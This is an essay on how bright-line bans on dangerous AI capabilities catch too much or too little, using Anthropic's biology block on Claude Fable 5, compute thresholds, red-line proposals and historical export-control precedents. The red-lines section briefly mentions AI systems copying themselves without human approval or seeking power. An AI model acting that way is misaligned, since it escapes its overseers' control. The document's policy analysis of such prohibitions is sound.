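# Over-inclusion and under-inclusion in bright-line bans on dangerous AI capabilities

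## What does it mean for a ban to catch too much or too little?

A bright-line ban forbids everything on one side of a stated line, so its enforcers have little to decide except which side a case falls on. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic applied such a ban to one of its own models, Claude Fable 5. It released the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared someone would use it to develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would also block a great many legitimate users and accepted that.

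The block's purpose was to keep expert help away from weapon makers. Its proxy, the easily checked feature that a rule uses in place of the harm it is meant to prevent, was whether a question concerned biology. Software can check that, but nobody can tell from the question alone what the person asking means to do with the answer. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article about rules for new technologies, analyses legal rules in the same way and borrows names for two kinds of error from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that its purpose does give reason to forbid.

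### Hart's park

Over-inclusion and under-inclusion remain problems even when everyone agrees on what a ban's words mean. They are separate from vagueness, although lawyers usually explain them with an example that Hart (1958) used to discuss vague wording. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A car plainly breaks the rule, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are harder cases. Hart used them to argue that general words have a core of settled meaning with a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it.

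*The Governance Misspecification Problem* keeps the meaning of "vehicle" fixed and changes the purpose of the rule. If the park's managers want only to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive, because it also shuts out electric cars and other vehicles that burn no diesel. If they want only to stop people playing loud music through speakers, the same rule is under-inclusive, because anyone can carry a speaker in by hand.

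The example can be extended beyond what the article says. If the worry is fumes, the rule also misses the diesel generator behind a food stall, and if the worry is music, it also turns away a car with the radio off. The rule therefore makes both errors under either purpose. A ban can easily be too broad for some people and too narrow for others, so asking which of the two it is is often the wrong question.

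We also have to settle what a ban is for before we can call it over-inclusive, and that can be hard. The park rule might serve a weighted mixture of safety, clean air and quiet that nobody wrote down. Fable's biology block raises the same problem. Someone who thinks it exists to stop amateurs will find a block on advanced drug-design questions excessive, while someone who thinks it exists to frustrate state weapons programmes, which Anthropic also names as a concern, may find the same block about right. They would disagree about the block's purpose, even though they would seem to be arguing about where to draw the line.

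Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller answered him with the example of a military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers this an unlucky example because one can argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. He prefers another of Fuller's examples, in which a railway station forbids sleeping to keep homeless people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a delayed train. Sleep is a physiological state and the passenger was in it, so the rule clearly applies. The result is silly, and a better definition of "sleep" would not fix it.

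### Why both errors are built into rules

Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) gives the fullest account of why rules keep catching too much or too little, and his article *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) condenses it. The argument starts from the fact that a rule applies to a class of events. As Schauer puts it, "There are no rules for particulars." Whoever writes a rule must therefore generalise over cases they have not seen, and most generalisations about people have exceptions.

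A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to put only responsible drivers on the road, and age tracks responsibility well enough on average. The rule still bars a careful fifteen-year-old from driving and allows a reckless forty-year-old to drive. DeCew (1994), in a book review, quotes the book's description of rules as "crude probabilistic generalizations" that will sometimes produce plainly wrong decisions. Lawmakers can reduce these errors by using smaller categories, since large ones produce errors more often. But even if a rule fits its purpose perfectly when it is enacted, a case that nobody imagined can arise later.

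Schauer argues that a rule is no longer working as a rule if officials set it aside whenever it misfires. He contrasts two ways of deciding, which he treats as points on a continuum. One official treats the wording as a rule of thumb and drops it whenever following it would not serve the rule's purpose. Another treats the wording itself as a reason to act, even when the outcome is wrong by the rule's own purpose. Schauer calls a generalisation "entrenched" when people treat it in this second way, and on his account a rule exists only to the extent that they do. If he is right, the errors are more than a sign of careless drafting, because anyone who asks for a bright line is asking officials to ignore its purpose some of the time.

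His contrast between a speed limit and an instruction to drive safely shows the advantage of a bright line. Under a limit of 55 miles per hour, a police officer measures a car's speed and writes a ticket if it is over the limit. She has no power to decide what speed is unlawful or which fast drivers deserve to be let off. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" must weigh the weather, the traffic and the driver for herself. That instruction is a standard, which states its aim and leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. *Rule Originalism* (Greene, 2016) draws a similar distinction in constitutional law, where applying a rule depends on identifying facts and not on practical judgement. The limit catches a safe driver doing 60 on an empty road and misses a dangerous one doing 50 in fog. An officer with perfect judgement would make neither mistake when applying the standard, but few officers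 have it. The limit is also much easier to follow and enforce, which is why lawmakers often knowingly accept its errors.

Over-inclusion can be easier to repair afterwards than under-inclusion. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a sign reading "No dogs allowed". The person at the door narrows the rule by admitting a well-behaved guide dog, but extends it by turning away a bear or a pig, which seems to claim more authority. Similarly, a judge or police officer who extends a legal prohibition to something it left out can seem to be legislating. Schauer warns that this impression depends on fearing wrongful uses of official power more than wrongful failures to use it. Where people share that fear, officials can make exceptions to an over-inclusive ban case by case, but an under-inclusive ban has to be amended by the people who wrote it.

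DeCew questions whether wording can matter this much, using roller blades and baby carriages as examples. Fuller's appeal to purpose settles both cases, because a rule meant to keep the park quiet should exclude the skates and admit the carriages. The entrenched meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle them as clearly. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida's *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* found that both text and purpose shape people's judgements about whether someone has broken a rule, with text counting for more overall. Purpose influenced spontaneous judgements, and conditions that encouraged analysis brought people closer to the text. If that carries over to regulators and company lawyers, who have plenty of time to analyse, the exact words of an AI ban will matter a great deal.

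### False positives, false negatives and dual use

Fable's biology block runs on safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those in a forbidden category. When a classifier blocks content outside that category, engineers call the mistake a false positive, which corresponds to over-inclusion. Under-inclusion corresponds to a false negative, where the classifier lets through content that belongs in the category.

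Over-inclusion is similar to a classifier's false positives, but not identical. Engineers count a classifier's mistakes against the category it was told to block, whereas over-inclusion is measured against the ban's purpose. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block considerably but deliberately kept it on fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. When the classifier stops a vaccine researcher's virology question, the engineers record no false positive, because virology is in the blocked category. The block is still over-inclusive, because the researcher is not building a weapon. A classifier with a very low error rate can therefore enforce a very over-inclusive rule.

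Both errors are hard to avoid in biology because so much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or steps can often serve beneficial and harmful ends. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug developer and a poisoner could type the same question, so a ban based only on the content of questions can't separate them, and making it stricter or looser only trades one error for the other. Separating them requires other information, such as who is asking, which is why Anthropic is working on special access for verified researchers.

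Whether an answer does harm also depends on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools available. A model that repeats what any library textbook contains provides almost no uplift. In its own assessments, Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. Uplift is a much better measure of the danger than whether a request concerns biology. But estimating it takes elaborate testing, and no classifier can determine it from a single request, so bans use a cruder proxy instead.

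### The lines an AI rule can draw

Legislators can choose among several kinds of bright-line ban, each triggered by a different fact. A use ban forbids using or supplying AI for a named purpose. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, forbids systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A capability ban forbids building, releasing or giving access to AI that can do a named dangerous thing. For example, a law might forbid releasing any model that can guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus.

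An input threshold is based on what went into a model, usually its training compute. This is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, used to train the model. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, gives the thresholds now in force. California's SB 53 counts a general-purpose model as a "frontier model" if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold for the most capable models is ten times lower, at 10^25, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is over the EU's threshold but under California's.

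A rule can also depend on the developer. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or more. Or a rule can name its target. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) recounts that the US government did this on 12 June 2026, when it placed export controls on Fable and a related, more restricted model, Mythos.

"Frontier model" ordinarily means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and statutes define it in different ways. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that the term is a proxy even without a numerical threshold, because it stands for models capable enough to threaten public safety, and a less capable or more specialised model might threaten it too. A compute threshold adds a second proxy, since compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for danger. At either step, a ban can miss a dangerous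 model or catch a harmless one.

### Bans and triggers

Some lines are only triggers, which means that crossing them brings duties such as testing or reporting but no ban. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data, but they could keep building. The EU's line is milder still in one respect, since a developer who crosses it may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. By contrast, when the US Commerce Department extended its export controls on chips in October 2023, it banned Nvidia from selling two of its AI chips in China.

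Over-inclusion does far more harm under a ban than under a trigger. Frontier-model laws are largely triggers, and Maldonado calls their over-inclusion a "compliance tax". The developer of a harmless model writes a risk framework, pays for audits, files reports, and then releases the model. Under a ban, the harmless model never appears, and everyone who would have used it goes without. Using a trigger instead of a ban does not reduce the harm from under-inclusion in the same way, because a dangerous model that the trigger misses reaches the public, without the required tests, just as it would if a ban missed it. A drafter can therefore set a trigger broadly, at a level where a ban would be hard to defend.

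When Fable's classifier flags a question, the system passes it to a less capable model, so the user loses only the difference between the two models. That difference may not matter to someone asking what a cholesterol reading means, but it may be the whole reason a drug designer wants the newer model. A restriction can also affect people it doesn't cover. According to Patro, the June 2026 export controls barred Anthropic from serving Fable to anyone who was not a US citizen, and because the company could not verify every user's citizenship, it withdrew the model from Americans as well.

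## When is an imprecise line still worth drawing?

A ban that stops many harmless things can still be worth having if the few harmful things it stops are bad enough. How bad they must be depends on how common they are and on what everyone else loses under the ban. Writing and enforcing the ban also takes resources, which economists who study law usually consider first.

### Who pays to work out what a law means

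In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what they cover. Lawmakers decide what a rule covers before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what a standard covers afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, uses the example of a water supply. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into it, while a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a spill, whether the chemical was one. The government pays for the toxicology once under the rule, whereas the standard leaves every factory to guess what a court would decide and the court to work it out again in each case. Rules therefore usually cost more to write than standards but less to use.

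A rule is worth the effort of writing when the same question comes up often. A rare harm seems to favour a standard, because lawmakers may never need the answer a rule would provide. But if a single occurrence would be a catastrophe, a court settles what the standard means only after the catastrophe, and until then developers have to guess. Kaplow's other main argument for rules is that people follow a law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires.

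Kaplow treats precision as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. A rule can be one crude number or fifty pages of tables, and a court applying a standard can also be crude, since a small dispute doesn't justify expert studies. In his view, extra detail is worthwhile when similar-looking acts differ greatly in the harm they do and information about them is easy to get. He also thinks detail can suit rare harms, because courts seldom have to apply the law and only the people it affects will learn it. For example, most drivers can ignore a complicated rule about which roads hazardous cargo may take, while the firms that carry such cargo will study it.

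The biology block on Claude Fable 5 doesn't fit that description, because its classifier has to evaluate every request. It is closer to another of Kaplow's cases, in which people know what they are doing but the enforcer can't easily find out. For that case, he makes no general recommendation in favour of more detailed rules.

Kaplow credits versions of several of these points to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) and Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). Diver adapts Ehrlich and Posner's classification of costs into four kinds. Changing a rule's precision changes how many people comply, how much the rule over- and under-includes, how hard it is to make, and how much it costs to apply. Diver also warns against caring about clarity alone. The rule "No person with a surname ending in a vowel may be a pilot" is perfectly clear, but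 it excludes people for a reason unrelated to their ability to fly.

Neither Diver's list of factors nor Ehrlich and Posner's gives a single prediction for rare and very large harms, because the factors favor different kinds of rules. Diver expects flexible or intricate rules where misclassifying a case does great harm, as it would with a bioweapon. He expects very clear rules where people can easily hide what they are doing, as with the unsafe transport of chemicals, and where officials must decide many cases. Someone misusing an AI model can hide their purpose, and the model may get millions of requests. Diver also expects legislatures to prefer vague wording because it leaves their members less to agree on. That is a reason to be a little suspicious when a legislature chooses a standard, since it may have done so to get the bill passed.

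Diver's discussion of airline pilots shows how he weighs these costs when one of the errors can kill everyone on a plane. In 1959, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred anyone over sixty from flying commercial airliners. It conceded that the data did not identify an age at which pilots became dangerous, and chose sixty because it had no more defensible option. The pilots' union objected that the rule grounded healthy, experienced people, but it lost in court. The agency also refused every pilot's request for an exemption without a hearing. The union eventually persuaded Congress to order a medical study, which found no convincing medical evidence for sixty or any other age. The study panel still recommended keeping the rule, because no available test predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace it.

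By the early 1980s, between 500 and 1,000 airline pilots were turning sixty each year, and training a new one cost about $250,000. Diver found the balance hard to strike, but he still favoured the age-sixty rule because individual screening would let some ageing pilots keep flying with problems no test could detect. With the stakes on both sides so hard to measure, he thought even a modest saving in enforcement costs was enough to justify keeping the rule.

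### The expected-cost test

Diver imagines that the purpose of the pilot rule is to retire a pilot when the risk of an accident, multiplied by its consequences, exceeds the cost of a replacement. The same idea works for any ban. Let p be the chance that an item on the forbidden side of the line is dangerous, L the loss from letting a dangerous item through, and B the benefit lost by wrongly banning a harmless one. Banning the item avoids an expected loss of pL and gives up an expected benefit of (1 − p)B. The ban pays when

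pL > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B/(B + L).

If banning a harmless item is as bad as missing a dangerous one, a ban is worth having only if more than half of the items it catches are dangerous. If missing a dangerous item is 1,000 times worse, that threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so a ban can be worth having even if 998 of every 1,000 items it catches are harmless.

Suppose an AI model receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 benign ones, so about 99% of its blocks are errors. The filter is still worth using if missing a harmful request does more than about 105 times as much harm as blocking a benign one (9,999 / 95), even though a log of blocked requests could make it look broken.

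Most of those errors occur because harmful requests are rare. In the table, the filter stays the same and only the number of harmful requests in the million changes.

| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests blocked | Benign requests blocked | Share of blocks that are errors | A miss must be worse than a wrong block by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% | 1.04 |
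| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 91% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 99.1% | 105 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 1,053 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 10,000 | 99.99% | 10,526 |

If harmful requests are ten times rarer, a miss has to be about ten times worse to justify the filter. So two people who agree on how well the filter works and how terrible an attack would be can still disagree about using it because they differ on how many users are malicious, which usually nobody knows well.

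The comparison also depends on the alternative, because a total ban can look reasonable next to doing nothing but very wasteful next to a decent filter. Suppose the company, still with 100 harmful requests in the million, considers blocking all biology. Compared with having no filter, that is worthwhile if a miss is about 10,000 times worse than a wrong block. But the company already has the filter, so the total block would stop only the five harmful requests that the filter misses, and it would block another 989,901 benign ones. To justify that, a miss must be almost 200,000 times worse than a wrong block. The choice of alternative matters for Fable, and the real error rates of biology filters come up later.

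L should be the expected loss from answering one harmful request, which is smaller than the loss from an attack because most harmful requests would never lead to one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack would be as bad as 100 million wrong blocks, but only one in 100,000 answered harmful requests leads to an attack. Then L is 1,000 times B. L is lower still if the model provides little uplift. B can also be smaller than it looks, such as when Fable's system passes a blocked question to a weaker model.

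Even if nobody can estimate L, a regulator may still be able to tell whether it is above or below the break-even point, which is 105 times B in the original example. If experts' estimates of L range from 1,000 to 10 million times B, the regulator should use the filter, and the experts don't need to agree on a figure. If the estimates range from 20 to 10 million times B, they don't settle whether to use it. But a better filter that wrongly stopped only 0.1% of benign requests would lower the break-even point to about 10.5 times B, and all of those estimates would then support using it.

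### The case for red lines

Campaigners for AI "red lines" want some prohibitions to hold without anyone having to apply this test afresh to every model and every request. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 and backed by more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations, urged governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, sets out the reasoning. Some of the proposed lines restrict what people may do with AI, such as mass surveillance of public spaces, while others restrict what AI systems themselves may do, such as copying themselves without human approval.

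The article first requires a line to be precise enough for someone to test whether a system will cross it. Drafters should start by describing behaviour that is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to shrink the grey area in between. Self-replication is a fairly good candidate because it consists of identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, since it is unclear whether it includes an AI system acquiring extra computing power to finish a job its user gave it. The article suggests either defining power-seeking as an action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future, or listing special cases. The suggested definition would seem to cover a system that installs a useful piece of software, so making the term testable would make the ban over-inclusive again.

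The article's second demand would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show in advance, and with high confidence, that their systems will stay within the lines. It compares this to nuclear power, where operators must prove that the chance of failure is extremely low before they may run a plant. Fines and lawsuits come after the event, and the article argues that they can't deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. It also argues that the required level of safety should depend on what people need protection from, even if developers don't yet know how to achieve it.

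The article also warns of a race to the bottom between companies and countries, and proposes the lines as a shared minimum. It calls them "non-negotiable", and the expected-cost test helps explain why that could be valuable. Suppose L is 1,000 times B, so the cut-off for p is about 0.1%, and the true chance that a model is dangerous is 0.5%. A company with billions of dollars at stake can get the model approved if it persuades an official that the chance is only 0.05%. Nobody can easily prove the company wrong, since these are guesses about rare events. A fixed line takes that estimate out of the negotiation. The FAA's flat refusal of exemptions had the same advantage. Diver points out that an agency which starts hearing petitions for waivers will lose much of what the simple rule was meant to save.

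This is a strong argument for having some fixed lines, but the burden of proof that goes with them has a very large drawback. The article concedes that many developers of systems based on large language models probably can't prove compliance. Taken literally, the proposal would keep those systems off the market, including any that would never have crossed a line. That could still be right if the losses are large enough, but it is a much bigger ban than the phrase "red lines" suggests, and anyone defending it has to count the benefits of all those systems as part of B.

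### Unlimited losses and delayed cures

An obvious objection to the expected-cost test is that it can justify banning anything. As L grows, the cut-off B/(B + L) shrinks towards zero. If the loss is unlimited, any chance above zero is enough to justify a ban, and one could argue that even a chemistry textbook creates a tiny chance of catastrophe. Averaging over uncertain estimates makes this problem worse. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 99% chance that L is ten times B and a 1% chance that it is ten million times B. The average is then about 100,000 times B, and nearly all of it comes from the estimate the regulator considers unlikely.

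One reply is that the losses are finite. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people alive is an expected loss of 0.008 lives, so it wouldn't justify a ban that led to even one death. This reply is weaker against people who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, since they consider the loss far larger.

A better reply is that a ban can also lead to catastrophe, because the answer to a biology question that might help cause a pandemic might also help someone stop one. If r is the chance that the answer prevents a catastrophe of the same size, the ban is worthwhile when (p − r)L exceeds (1 − p)B. However large L becomes, that can't happen unless p is greater than r. When L is huge, the choice depends on whether the technology does more to cause disasters or to prevent them, which people can investigate. Red-line advocates also don't need the extreme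 version of their argument. The article objects to exposing humanity to a "substantial risk" of extinction, which is much narrower than objecting to any conceivable risk.

Another objection is that a ban can also kill people, by delaying things that would have saved them. Suppose a new treatment will save 10,000 lives a year, and a ban on AI help with biology delays it by a month, so about 830 people die who would have lived. Suppose the ban also lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people. If it lowers that chance by one in a million, it saves 100 lives on average and does more harm than good. If it lowers it by one in 100,000, it saves 1,000 lives on average, slightly more than are lost to the delay. These numbers are invented too, but the real argument looks much the same. Careful people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how much a ban reduces the risk,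 which in this example is enough to change whether the ban saves lives overall.

A delay is temporary and extinction is permanent, as defenders of bans often point out, but the deaths of patients during the delay are permanent too. The comparison therefore depends on how many people each error affects and how likely each error is. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues more persuasively that a disaster might itself block further progress for generations. If so, letting a dangerous system through would also delay cures, and those losses belong in L.

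Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that lawmakers can do this kind of weighing. He argues that new technologies from the printing press to the elevator provoked wonder, then fear and then bad legislation. He thinks lawmakers lack the detailed knowledge they would need and can't predict where a technology is going. He adds that large companies help shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that rules go out of date because agencies find them so laborious to update. He would mostly leave AI to general law on harm, contracts, fraud and crime, with courts adapting it case by case.

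Dickinson's point about large companies weakens the claim that bright lines resist pressure. Because a fixed line is hard to bargain over once it exists, companies have a strong reason to bargain over where it goes. His remedy suits harms that happen often and that a defendant can pay for. Courts can learn from a hundred defamation cases about chatbots, but they can't learn that way from a pandemic, and no company could compensate the victims. He makes a good case against technology-specific rules for ordinary harms, but a much weaker one against a few lines around extreme harms.

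### Principles first, rules later

Another option, between a fixed ban and no new law, is to start with a standard and tighten it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends roughly this for the most capable AI systems. Its "principles" are standards, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure. A rule would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and make regulators' jobs easier, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage companies to comply on paper without making anything safer.

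Schuett and colleagues would have governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outside bodies watch closely how companies apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The law should then probably become more rule-based over time. They accept that some requirements could be rules from the start. Their advice depends on seven assumptions, which they list:

- People understand the risks poorly, and those risks are changing fast.
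- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are the people best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with not knowing exactly what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who rejects some of these points may prefer more rules. Under their plan, regulators who don't yet know enough must closely oversee companies that have the wrong incentives, which is a little uncomfortable. They recognize this, so they want outside bodies involved and treat building expertise as urgent. If governments adopt the principle but never hire the experts, companies will decide for themselves what "safe and secure" means.

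Close oversight addresses the weakness of standards for rare disasters. A regulator who examines a model before release decides what the principle requires before anyone is hurt, so nobody has to wait for a court case. This takes more work than checking a number, but there are few frontier developers, and Diver's argument for bright lines is strongest when officials face huge numbers of cases. The argument for principles is therefore stronger for a regulator reviewing a handful of models than for a classifier sorting millions of questions.

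Schuett and colleagues' case for principles doesn't rule out red lines. It mostly concerns the safety measures that developers must take, where principles make sense because nobody is sure which measures work best. A government can ban a particular outcome without knowing that. For example, it could forbid releasing a model that gives strangers working instructions for a biological weapon, and leave developers to find out how to prevent this. It would still need a way to tell whether a given model provides such instructions.

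## How did earlier technical limits in law go wrong?

To enforce a ban on a dangerous outcome, officials need something they can check, and governments were choosing measurements for this purpose long before they worried about AI models. The closest precedent is a limit on exports of fast computers, which the United States imposed in 1991 and kept until 2006. Government auditors, industry lobbyists and congressional researchers all documented its problems in detail.

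### The supercomputer limit

The US government wanted to keep other countries from using American computers to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Anyone exporting one to a country of concern had to accept strict safeguards, and the government could refuse the sale, so the limit was stricter than a reporting duty but less strict than a ban.

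Engineers calculated a computer's MTOPS score from its design by working out how fast each processor could do arithmetic, adjusting for the length of the numbers it handled, and combining the results. An official could check the score without knowing the buyer's plans, but it was only loosely related to weapons. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion takes secret data from real tests as well as a fast computer. *Export Controls* (GAO, 1998), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes a Department of Energy study with similar findings. The study concluded that a country new to nuclear weapons could design a crude one on a personal computer, and that China, which had test data, stood to gain most from faster machines.

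In 1991 the limit suited its purpose fairly well, because few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them. Then ordinary computers reached the limit, and the government kept raising it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) made the first big change, to 1,500 MTOPS. Reforms announced in October 1995 divided countries into groups starting in January 1996, so the figures from January 1996 on are for civilian buyers in the group that included Russia and China.

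| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months. Without those increases, it would have covered office equipment. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the 1991 definition of a supercomputer. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), Senator Joseph Lieberman remarked that children's PlayStations now had this kind of computing power.

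Even with the increases, the rule covered ordinary machines whenever an update came late. In the autumn of 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to cross the limit at the time. The government had announced a higher limit in July, but Congress had imposed a six-month wait, so the change didn't take effect until January. Hoydysh (2000), in *Prepared Testimony of Dan Hoydysh*, told senators that the delay kept Apple from selling the machine in over fifty countries. He was speaking for a coalition of computer companies that included Apple, and he may have overstated the problem, because the six-month wait applied to a rule under which sellers notified the government of a sale and agencies had ten days to object. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* describes how Apple ran an advert boasting that the US government had classified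 a personal computer as a weapon.

The industry wanted a shorter wait. The House voted 415 to 8 to cut it to 60 days, and the Senate followed with a vote of 86 to 11 (Computerworld, 2000).

Raising the limit also caused problems, because some of the newly permitted machines were useful to weapons designers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) examined the August 2000 increase from 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS. A study for the Departments of Defense and Commerce had found 47 military applications running on computers in that range. The government chose 28,000 because it expected eight-processor business machines scoring 26,000 to be widely available within months. The limit, originally an estimate of where the danger started, was now based on a forecast of what computer makers would sell next. GAO complained that nobody had worked out what other countries could do with machines at each level, so it was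 impossible to say how much each increase reduced security.

The government had also tried making the limit depend on the buyer. From 1996, a civilian buyer in Russia or China could have a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while a military buyer needed a licence starting at 2,000 MTOPS. Licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, but exporters now had to decide whether a Chinese company was civilian, sometimes without information that only the government had. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Inspectors who later visited a buyer could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating.

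### Clusters

By the late 1990s, engineers were linking cheap computers into clusters that worked as a single machine, and a limit on individual computers didn't cover them. GAO reported that people had built clusters from freely available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. India, one of the restricted countries, had clusters too. The limit was now both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A bank in Moscow needed a licence for a single server rated at 30,000 MTOPS, while another buyer could build a cluster twice as powerful from parts that needed no licence.

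GAO called the U.S. system for controlling exports of high-performance computers ineffective. A committee advising the Commerce Department had looked at three other ways to measure a computer's performance, but none of them solved the problem of clusters, because a measure of one machine doesn't capture what a buyer can do by linking many together.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats the limit as a complete failure, arguing that by this point anyone with a supply of smaller computers could easily exceed any limit the government set. GAO's other reports suggest it still did some good. In 1998 GAO found no solid evidence for the claim that fast computers had become impossible to control. American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar export rules. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory also told GAO that a cluster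 was harder to run than to build, because its operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. When the government proposed raising the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) objected that countries of concern would be able to buy machines they had struggled to build for themselves. The limit probably did little against a skilled and patient team but slowed down others. McLoughlin and Fergusson also report that its defenders thought a flawed measure everyone understood was better than none.

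The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the flawed formula. The old one counted the arithmetic on short numbers that ordinary chips did for multimedia, and so overstated their scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. The new one counted only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplied a machine's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 if the machine used vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers and suited some important security work, and by 0.3 if it didn't. The limit was a weighted score of 0.75, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 / 0.9) and a machine made of ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion (0.75 / 0.3).

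This was a better proxy, but it didn't stop people from building clusters. The Bureau set the limit partly because Chinese clusters already ranked among the world's fastest computers. In effect, it gave up on controlling machines that anyone could assemble and concentrated on expensive, specially built ones that a government might still control. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) found that the White House had again failed to give Congress the full security analysis that the law required.

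The 2006 rule also shows that outdated limits can easily remain in a long set of regulations. Officials had raised the main limit several times but "repeatedly overlooked" a related figure of 500 MTOPS in a section about processing times. Anti-terrorism controls still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the power of a 1980s Intel 386 chip, and the Bureau kept that threshold after converting it into the new units.

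### Driverless cars and weapons in orbit

The supercomputer limit suited its purpose at first and later became outdated, but Nevada's driverless-car law was wrong from the start. In 2011 the state passed AB511, the first American law to authorise and regulate such cars. The law, as quoted in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, defined an "autonomous vehicle" as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to let a machine duplicate or mimic human behaviour.

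Soon after Nevada passed a law on self-driving cars, commentators noticed that its definition already covered many new cars. An automatic collision-avoidance system briefly takes control without waiting for the driver, so a family car with one could fall under demanding rules written for cars with nobody driving. The legislature had to repeal the law and pass another with a more detailed definition.

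Schauer is probably right that exceptions can repair an over-inclusive rule. A restaurant that bans dogs can still let in a guide dog, and an official could have quietly declined to apply the first version of Nevada's law to family cars. But people who must invest years ahead, such as a carmaker deciding whether to sell thousands of cars in the state, will want the text changed rather than rely on an official's goodwill, because the next official might apply the law as written.

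The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, read literally, had the opposite problem. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to exploit a gap in this wording with its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which sent a missile into an orbital path and brought it down on its target before it completed a circuit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts an object as "in orbit" only once it has completed a circuit, and on that reading the system was lawful. The missile could also approach from directions that American early-warning radar didn't cover. The United States expanded its radar, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named fractional orbital missiles.

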